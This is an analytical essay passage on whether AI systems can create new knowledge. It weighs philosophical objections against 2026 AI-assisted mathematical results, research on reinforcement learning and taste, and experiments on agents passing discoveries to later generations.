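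Their other argument is that two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. In the 1960s, researchers taught pigeons to tell whether a photograph had people in it. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason. In a more recent study, language models and people judged how reliable various news sources were, and their final verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts, even if the uncertainty was stated in the material they had been given.

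This last finding is a problem for premise 5, because a machine that cannot tell a well-supported idea from a merely plausible one will keep ideas that are plausible but wrong. An outside verifier would catch many of them, but only some fields have one.

The reply's economic evidence is weaker. It cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast that depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. "Teaching to the test" also cannot explain every result. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that models have solved some open problems in mathematics, but they count this as another example of performance on individual tasks. Nobody could have trained a model on the answers to those problems, because no one had solved them. Such results are the kind of evidence needed to support premise 5, although they do not show that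 a system can handle everything a person can, which is the point in dispute with Chen and colleagues.

### What the records leave out

Yann LeCun objects to premise 4. In a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". According to The Yale Review, people who agree do so partly because human beings are curious, have bodies, care about what happens to them and constantly interfere with the world to see what it does.

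Interfering matters because it can separate causes that always appear together. In Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the tool paper, children played with a virtual machine that lit up and made music when certain blocks were on it. If the machine has only ever lit up with a red block and a blue block on it together, watching it do so again won't show whether it needs both. Taking the red block off might show this at once. In the study, even four-year-olds experimented without prompting and worked out which blocks made the machine go.

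Language models did badly on the same problem, even though the researchers had given them the results of the children's own experiments in writing. The models had the evidence that acting had produced but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by acting, also struggled. The experiment therefore suggests that the AI systems of the time were poor at working out causes, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine has to act for itself to learn them.

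The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a better version of the argument in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Records of human knowledge cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made yet, and they include the mistakes of their time. A machine that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained the weather by spirits, and more reading would only have confirmed this. To discover the error, it would have had to make predictions and see them fail. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over long periods. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

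This is an argument against stopping at premise 4, but hardly one against premise 5, which already requires the machine to try things and keep what works. AlphaProof's "world" was a piece of software, and any system that can run a program or order a laboratory test can get some experience of this kind. So the disagreement is mainly about how much of the final system will consist of what it learned from people. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis rejects LeCun's view that large models are a dead end. He leans towards thinking that general AI needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continuous learning and long-term planning. But he is sure that large models will be a key component of it, and questions only whether they will be the only one.

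Learning from experience can involve a wait that reading does not. In the Sana interview, Deutsch gives the example of an astronomer who has to launch a satellite and wait three years for the data. A faster computer won't make the data arrive any sooner.

### Can old ideas add up to a new one?

The last objection is that no amount of trying will help if every attempt is a mixture of old ideas. Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, borrows the term "span" from the mathematics of vectors, where it means everything you can reach by combining a given set of directions. For example, by walking east, west, north and south you can reach any point on the floor, but never the ceiling. Heninger claims that neural networks can reach any point in the span of the ideas they were trained on and nothing outside it, while people sometimes add a new direction. He would be surprised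 if an AI trained only on Euclid's geometry invented hyperbolic geometry by 2050, or if one trained on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism.

Hyperbolic geometry is a good test case because its history is well known. Euclid assumed that through any point not on a line there is exactly one line parallel to it. For two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove this from his other assumptions. In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each supposed instead that there could be more than one parallel, kept Euclid's other assumptions and worked out what followed. They got a strange but apparently consistent geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Everything they started from was already known, including the method of denying an assumption to see what follows. So a useful new concept can be built from old ones, at least if denying something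 counts as a way of combining ideas.

Heninger could say that it doesn't count, but then the argument depends on which operations and building blocks one allows, a difficulty he recognizes. Chess programs have taught grandmasters to push the pawn at the edge of the board more often in the middle of the game. That is new if the building blocks are known strategies, but not if they are legal moves. Similarly, if the building blocks are letters, nothing people have ever written is new, since it is all in the span of the alphabet.

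That makes the objection less interesting as a claim about what is possible, but a serious objection about search remains. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters. Some of them state laws of physics that nobody has discovered, and no machine will find them by trying strings at random. Heninger doubts that searching a larger set can always replace creativity, because some sets are too large to search. His best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which a few hundred deaf children created in less than a decade, far too quickly to have tried out gestures at random. But the children had guidance. They brought gestures from home, and their brains may have come with much of what a language needs. Premise 4 is supposed to provide this sort of guidance for a machine.

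It is also unclear whether people ever go beyond combining what they already know. Demis Hassabis doubts that current models could form a genuinely new concept, and suspects that they would fail to rediscover relativity from the evidence Einstein had (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*). Yet his research on patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area needed for memory, suggested that imagination works by recombining pieces of past experience.

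The mathematics of symmetry shows how far old ideas can go and where the difficulty lies. By the 16th century, Italian mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, where the highest power is *x*⁴. In the 1770s Joseph-Louis Lagrange asked why the formulas worked. The four letters in the expression (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) can be arranged in 24 ways, but the expression takes only three values. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, they are 21, 24 and 25. Lagrange saw that having only three values let him reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one, which he could already solve. To do the same for the fifth degree, he needed an expression in five letters that took only three or four values, but none exists.

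About fifty years later Niels Henrik Abel, who had read Lagrange, proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois, who had also read Lagrange, went further and studied the swaps themselves. His work began group theory, which physicists now use to describe the symmetries of nature. As Grant Sanderson tells the story in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, each of them took up an existing idea. But the French Academy rejected Galois's papers, with some reason, because they were hard to follow and his proof was incomplete. Mathematicians took roughly a century from Lagrange's question to agree that the idea was good.

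Some ideas take much longer to be accepted. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* notes that Aristarchus put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, and that people rejected this for the same reason later held against Copernicus: the stars did not appear to shift, as they should if the Earth moved. Most astronomers had accepted the theory long before anyone measured that shift, so they must have judged it in other ways, such as by how much it explained and how well it fitted with the rest of physics. A machine that kept only what passed a quick test would have thrown out Aristarchus's system and probably Galois's work too. Combining old ideas may be enough to produce a new concept, but a machine would also need some of that judgement to choose which combinations to keep.

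## How far AI systems have gone beyond what they were taught

AI systems have solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so nobody could have taught them the answers. They did this in fields where computers can now judge some kinds of new work within hours, by timing a program or checking every step of a proof, whereas mathematicians took decades to agree that Galois's idea was good. It is harder to tell whether the AI systems needed new ideas or only new combinations of old ones.

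### Changing a program and keeping what works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is about as direct a test of premise 5 as anyone has built. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that scores programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, the system then repeats a cycle:

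1. It takes some programs from a database, which at first holds only the starting program.
2. It puts them in a prompt for a language model, which writes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers. For example, it may hold separate populations or reserve places for programs of different lengths. This helps prevent the search from settling too early on a fairly good design, as happened in the virtual medicine experiment with the groups that could see all of each other's work.

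AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice brings the 4 × 4 case down to 49. The saving from 49 to 48 grows with larger matrices, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and use the same method again inside each block. For matrices with about a million rows, ten rounds of this take about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve's method relied on complex numbers, but mathematicians soon adapted it to avoid them.

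The language model contributed a series of ideas about how to search for such methods. It used them to improve a search program, which then found the one with 48 multiplications. The AlphaEvolve team also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%, which suggests that small steps often reach what people have already found and sometimes go further.

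AlphaEvolve's method does not depend on one company's models. Other developers soon built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own open version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and, with equal budgets, beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine.

AlphaEvolve still depends on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing what the system produced. Much of the difficulty had moved from finding the answer to writing the evaluator.

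### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow obeying them could reach infinite speed in a finite time, known as blowup. In 2026, AI systems did much of the work on two proofs that it can. OpenAI published the first on 8 September, for a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released the second, which needs no outside force, on 20 November.

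The history of the forced problem best shows what was new. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that they used a variation of a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

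The strategy starts with a smooth flow and adds fine ripples to it. The larger flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate. They then act as the larger flow for a set of even finer ripples. Suppose the first round takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into one second, and if the speed doubles in each, it grows without limit as the second ends.

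The hard part is keeping the outside force smooth. Each round needs a small correction to the force, and fine corrections are steep. A ripple a thousandth as high as another but a million times finer is a thousand times steeper. The corrections must shrink much faster than the ripples get finer. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept the force smooth for one simple equation, but it came out rough for others. With a lot of help from language models, Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant of the method that kept it smooth for two more equations, including Euler's. Tao thought the variant would very likely work for Navier–Stokes too.

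This is close to what premise 5 describes. People had already found the approach, and AI systems helped find a change that extended it. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea.

OpenAI's proof is harder to judge, because Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the model came to work on the forced problem. According to a Live Science report of September 2026, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Few other people were pursuing the forced route, and Buckmaster doubts that a model given only the problem would have arrived at it within days. If OpenAI's agents had no hint, they chose a promising direction that most experts had passed over; otherwise, people supplied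 perhaps the most valuable guess, and the agents used it to complete the proof.

In either case the agents had help dividing up the work. The Portuguese-language article *Navier-Stokes* describes how OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove blowup and others to prove that flows stay smooth. About 10,000 agents worked on the version that succeeded. They first solved a related problem about the Euler equations and had a full proof after about 88 hours. Solving an intermediate problem like this reduces how much a machine has to guess.

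Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof for the unforced problem follows "one of the expected paths". In this approach, a computer first builds an approximate flow that looks the same each time one zooms in by a certain factor. Mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. An abstract for a talk at the University of Cambridge describes an earlier proof of this type for the Euler equations in a container with smooth walls. In January 2026 Quanta Magazine described a team that had found more candidates for blowup in simpler equations but had not yet proved that any of them was real. So experts knew what a proof might look like but lacked a person or system able to carry it out.

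### A hypothesis that most experts believed

In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief about how hard certain logic puzzles are. In these puzzles, called 3-SAT, the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Every extra variable doubles the number of choices, so 100 variables allow about 1.27 × 10^30.

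Better methods had reduced the growth per variable from a factor of 2 to about 1.31. According to the hypothesis, there is some factor above 1 that no method can beat. The new algorithms beat every such factor, even 1.001, once a puzzle has enough variables. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* adds that the algorithms are purely theoretical and will not make practical software faster. OpenAI's algorithm also counts all the solutions, which was not necessary to refute the hypothesis.

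According to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026), OpenAI's model found its refutation on 16 October. Anthropic says its own model discovered the core algorithm on the same day, without human input. Henrich and Muthukrishna would probably see two discoveries on one day as a sign that the ideas behind them were already available. That inference is weaker for machines than for people, because the two companies train their models on much of the same text and may well be giving them the same famous problems.

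In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that within days, researchers posted simpler proofs that the hypothesis was false. They evidently already had most of the tools to show it, but knowing it was false was itself a large hint. Researchers had based hundreds of results on the hypothesis since 1999, and most had little reason to spend years trying to refute something they believed. An easy step can stay undiscovered for a long time if nobody tries that direction, and a company can set a model to work on an unpopular direction at little cost.

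### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

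In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, proved that more than two thirds of these zeros are on the line, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request to prove the whole hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other agents check its approaches, while the people supervising it did little more than encourage it.

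Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, found that both main tools in Claude's proof had been available for more than two decades, one from Enrico Bombieri and the other from work by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye used their papers to give a new proof of a closely related result and asked whether somebody could have combined the methods 26 years before Claude did. This is a clear case of recombination. It also suggests that the mathematical literature holds many useful pairs of ideas that nobody has put together, because most people can know both ideas in only a small share of the pairs.

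On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, again found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, two groups of Lean experts confirmed it was correct.

Before then, many mathematicians had expected a proof to require new theory. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which Tao said he thought it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Accounts so far suggest it took a new connection. Tao's first impression was that the proof used the full power of recent work in two advanced fields, arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry.

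Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* also describes a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. The argument connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the 19th century. One of its central ideas is to build objects that are both highly divisible and limited in size, and to exploit the conflict between these properties. In a very simple case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be 0.

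On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on the proof. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that Holtz evaluates a weighted sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. If the sum stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis follows, because a single zero off the line would make the sum exceed that limit. This argument uses only results that predate the November proof. But the note relies on the Lean code for the hardest part, showing that the sum does stay below the limit.

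The idea most likely to be new is in that hardest part, which uses a long chain of theta lifts, transformations that carry one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Mathematicians have used single lifts for decades, but in this proof the chain gets longer as the primes involved get larger, roughly in proportion to their square root. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the overall approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, while Claude supplied key steps, including the length of the chain. If this account is right, Claude used an existing tool in a new way.

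James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new theory. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, said OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, contained many ideas that people had "toyed with". But Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that his first impression of the full proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". Maynard had also said that the approaches in the August result offered no pathway to the full hypothesis.

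Their comments suggest that the final proof did not come from gradually improving the previous best result. A search that kept building on the two-thirds theorem might have raised the proportion further without ever proving the full hypothesis, since even 100% of the zeros, in the sense mathematicians use here, would leave room for rare exceptions. Small steps seem to have been important within the proof, where Lean could check each one, but choosing where to start was a different kind of decision. For the full hypothesis, a person who had worked on number theory for years made much of that decision.

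Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have found a proof, without using AI. Mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft. If it is correct, people were closer to a solution than almost anyone realised.

### What makes mathematics unusually favourable

Until recently, formal checking took too much human work to guide a search. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that putting one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form that a computer can check takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI's system did it in 17 hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because many agents worked during those 17 hours, but the reduction in human work is still very large. The checker is also simple and strict. Hindustan Times' *Why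 mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program does the checking, and programmers have written several versions in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all.

Some results hardly need to be checked in Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions by finding one explicit set of formulas that contradicts it. Such a counterexample may be very hard to find, but a computer algebra program can check it almost instantly.

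Readers also see only a selection of the results. OpenAI released 706 at once in October, in what mathematicians now call "The Drop", but a list of solved problems does not show how many the models attempted. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's own mathematical advisory panel has recommended that companies publish how they select tasks. The autumn results show that AI systems can extend human mathematics a long way, but without that information they do not show how often the systems succeed on a problem picked at random.

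### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

A model could have gained the ability to do such work from its training text, or later from practice with a verifier. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

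Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 60% of attempts but no longer uses the approach that sometimes worked on the second.

| | Average with one attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

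Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models when given a few attempts at a problem, but that the original models overtook them when given many. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They concluded that the training of the time had mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already produce. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did add new ones.

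However, a model given hundreds of attempts at a problem with a numerical answer will sometimes get it right by luck. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the reasoning was right too, and by that measure reinforcement learning did extend what models could solve. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of task. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

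*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) is the most relevant of these experiments to premise 5. The researchers first taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in a row. The model learned to combine pairs of operations it had not practised together, and to combine more than two. Training it to predict written solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. So practice with a verifier can teach a model to combine what it knows, not just recall it more reliably.

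The dispute may also matter less for long problems than for short ones. In the example of the 20-step solution, a higher success rate per step reduced the number of tries needed from hopelessly many to about eight. Even if training only brought out what was already there, the model can now solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before. These experiments also used small models that are now old, on problems far shorter than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

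### Unfamiliar puzzles and old books

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles call for little inherited knowledge. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o, a model trained mainly to predict text, solved about 5% of the first version. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, solved 76% within the contest's spending limit and 88% with 172 times as much computing.

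The jump was good evidence against the view that language models can only repeat familiar solutions. It was less impressive by Chollet's definition, which rewards efficiency, because OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training and the higher score was very expensive. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. It compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system can no longer make up for slow learning with many extra tries.

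Another way to distinguish what a model discovers from what it was taught is to limit what it has read. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal described Hassabis's proposal to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. The date suits the test because most of what Einstein needed was available by then, but nobody yet thought of gravity as the curvature of space and time.

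A pass would be strong evidence for premise 5, since the machine would have made the same progress that took Einstein four years of his hardest work. But the questions would need care, because asking the machine for a new theory of gravity would tell it where to look. The final theory could be checked against Mercury's orbit, but there would be few checks along the way.

A failure would be hard to interpret, because there may not be enough old text to train a capable model. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues have trained a family of small models called Ranke-4B on historical texts, including one model trained on nothing later than 1913. They used about 80 billion tokens, while developers train leading models on many trillions. A model that small would probably fail at general relativity even if somebody gave it the textbooks. Later writing can also get into the training data by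 mistake. A library may file a 1950 edition of an 1890 book, with a modern introduction, under 1890, and a few such pages could spoil the test.

### Choosing what to try next

Alpöge's choice of approach and Einstein's choice of gravity are examples of what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Two measures of taste from 2026 support different conclusions.

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time so that differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, the model used the computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency on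 this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. Someone guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, so even the best model's advantage over guessing is uncertain. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

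Feedback is a likely reason that newer models improved rapidly on *TasteVal* but did no better on *TASTE*. In *TasteVal*, a model that chooses a poor experiment sees the result and can choose a better one next, so the task is a search with a verifier, as premise 5 requires. In *TASTE*, the model has to judge a proposal by reading it, more like a funding committee, and has no result to learn from. The tasks differ in other ways too, and *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have worked.

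### Where nobody can write the verifier

Even in mathematics, Lean checks only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. A person has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. For a famous conjecture this is manageable, because experts have agreed on the wording. For a new theory, someone first has to decide which definitions are worth having, and no program can score those choices.

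Mathematicians also want to know why a statement is true. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao's complaint about the Riemann proof: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Progress since then has been quick, and greatest where it could be measured. Lines in a proof are easy to count, and Anthropic's team reduced their number by 99.6% in five days. How well a proof explains its result is a matter of judgement, and people have done much of the explaining, although Holtz had help from ChatGPT. Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using a Lean proof as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a version that others can follow.

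The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau thinks machines are much better at solving problems than at posing important ones, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*. People posed all three of the autumn problems. The value of a good question often becomes clear only after decades of later work, as it did with Riemann's, so developers cannot easily reward a model for asking good questions during training. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* makes a similar point using Copernicus's theory.

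Outside mathematics and programming, there may also be only one chance to test an answer. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A planner cannot test 650 versions of a wedding and choose the best, and the guests may disagree about which was best.

Such work is also hard to use as evidence because we lack a way to score a model's answers, which we need to measure its progress. A benchmark can use expert opinion instead, as *TASTE* does. But if people would match the experts only about 77% of the time, a model could become a better judge of research than the experts and still lose points for disagreeing with them.

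## What AI systems gain by communicating, and what this implies for the pace of progress

Groups of AI agents, including one of 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, produced some of the results of 2026. A group that large may simply do more work than one agent. If communication helps machines as it helped people under premises 1 to 3, agents should also learn things from each other that they could not have worked out alone, and later agents should build on what they learned.

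*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) predicts that the next leap in intelligence will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. The paper rejects the idea that one machine will improve itself until it far surpasses everyone. On its account, each earlier leap came from a new kind of group, not a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

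The historical part of this argument is weaker than the part about machines. Biologists disagree about whether group size or diet better explains primate brain size, and if brains and culture evolved together, the leap in human intelligence required better individual brains as well as better groups. The main evidence about machines comes from a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on.

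### A model that argues with itself

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked at what models write while they work on a problem. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and to four models without that training. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often the reasoning did four things that people do in conversation:

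- ask a question and answer it
- switch to another point of view or approach
- object to an earlier idea, as in "Wait, that can't be right"
- reconcile two conflicting ideas

Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same base model, but among pieces of similar length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to include a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to switch approach.

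This shows only that the better reasoners write more conversationally. To test whether writing this way helps, Kim and colleagues took a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then strengthened the pattern while the model worked on number puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy over 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the pattern, and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

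The improvement is large, but conversation may not be the cause. Strengthening a random conversational pattern helped only about four points more than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation. Most of the benefit seems to come specifically from surprise, and a model that writes "Oh!" may be more likely to check its work. The altered model did check its answers almost six more times per puzzle. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking, backtracking and similar strategies explain less than a quarter of the improvement, but the rest doesn't necessarily come from conversation.

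They also trained a small model on these puzzles by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and a standard format but never a conversational style. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its responses included more self-questioning and self-contradiction. In another test, they first trained some copies of the model on dialogues between imaginary problem-solvers and others on correct solutions written in a single voice. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the first group solved 38% of the puzzles and the second 28%. With a different small model, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. However, the first model eventually caught up without any training on dialogues, so the dialogues may mostly have sped up early learning.

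Evans and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the greater accuracy of leading reasoning models. The experiments that changed model behaviour used much smaller models and mostly one kind of puzzle. The conversation also happens inside a single network, not between minds. The model resembles a person who has heard many arguments and learned to argue with herself. This fits the developmental reading, in which communication helps build an ability that a mind can then use alone.

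### Learning from earlier agents

An older experiment is closer to cultural inheritance. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, used reinforcement learning to train small networks on tasks such as finding the right order in which to visit several goals. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, at first all the time, then less and less, until it had to act without help. It was rewarded only for its own performance, so it could ignore what it saw.

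A series of generations did better than one agent with the same total experience. On a task of learning a long sequence of digits, agents that had watched a single earlier generation beat an agent that had trained for as long as five generations combined. Part of this advantage comes from starting afresh rather than from cultural learning, because a network that trains for a long time can get stuck in behaviour it learned early. Resetting part of a single network also helped, but combining resets with generations worked best.

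On the digit task, agents that had trained with very accurate demonstrators became worse at building on earlier generations, because they relied on copying and explored too little to improve on what they copied. If the demonstrators were too erratic, the agents never learned to use them at all. In the main experiments, Cook and colleagues chose the best agent for the next generation to watch, whereas learners in Henrich's model have to work out for themselves whom to copy.

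*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could invent something and pass it on. Two agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One saw the symptoms and could act on them, while the other had the treatment manual. Every character they sent used up time. With enough time for 2,000 characters per round, they wrote in English and usually succeeded. With only enough for 150, they nearly always failed unless they could also discuss each round afterwards without using up time. When they could, some pairs invented codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant playing a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting on the left. The codes often had rules, so an agent could sometimes understand a combination that neither had used before. Even so, most attempts under the tight limit failed.

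After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds, but none of the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and they asked about symbols they did not recognise. Some codes were much easier to learn than others. One GPT-5.4 pair succeeded in 85% of later rounds when it stayed together and 97% with a newcomer, while an Opus 4.7 pair's success rate fell from 94% to 55%. Llama 3.3, an older model, never invented a code but partly learned some that stronger models had invented.

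Llama's success resembles that of the chimpanzees that learned from others how to get at the peanuts, but here the agents invented the skill without a human supplying it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have what they need for cumulative culture. But the experiment shows only that agents can inherit an invention. It does not show that they will keep building on it, because there was only one handover and the new pairs could not discuss how to improve the code.

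*TerraLingua* (2026) follows many generations of agents in a simulated world. Twenty agents started on a grid where they had to find food and could have offspring. Each lived at most 100 time steps and had little memory, but could leave notes for others to read and revise. Afterwards, another AI model judged how new each note was and which earlier notes it drew on.

The agents developed long chains of notes, the longest in each run averaging 175. In one run, an invitation to collaborate led to a list of project ideas, then to rules for sharing energy and a master plan. When agents could write notes but not read them, the chains stayed short. More memory did not substitute for reading notes, as agents that could look back over 20 time steps instead of one wrote about half as many notes each, and their populations died out sooner.

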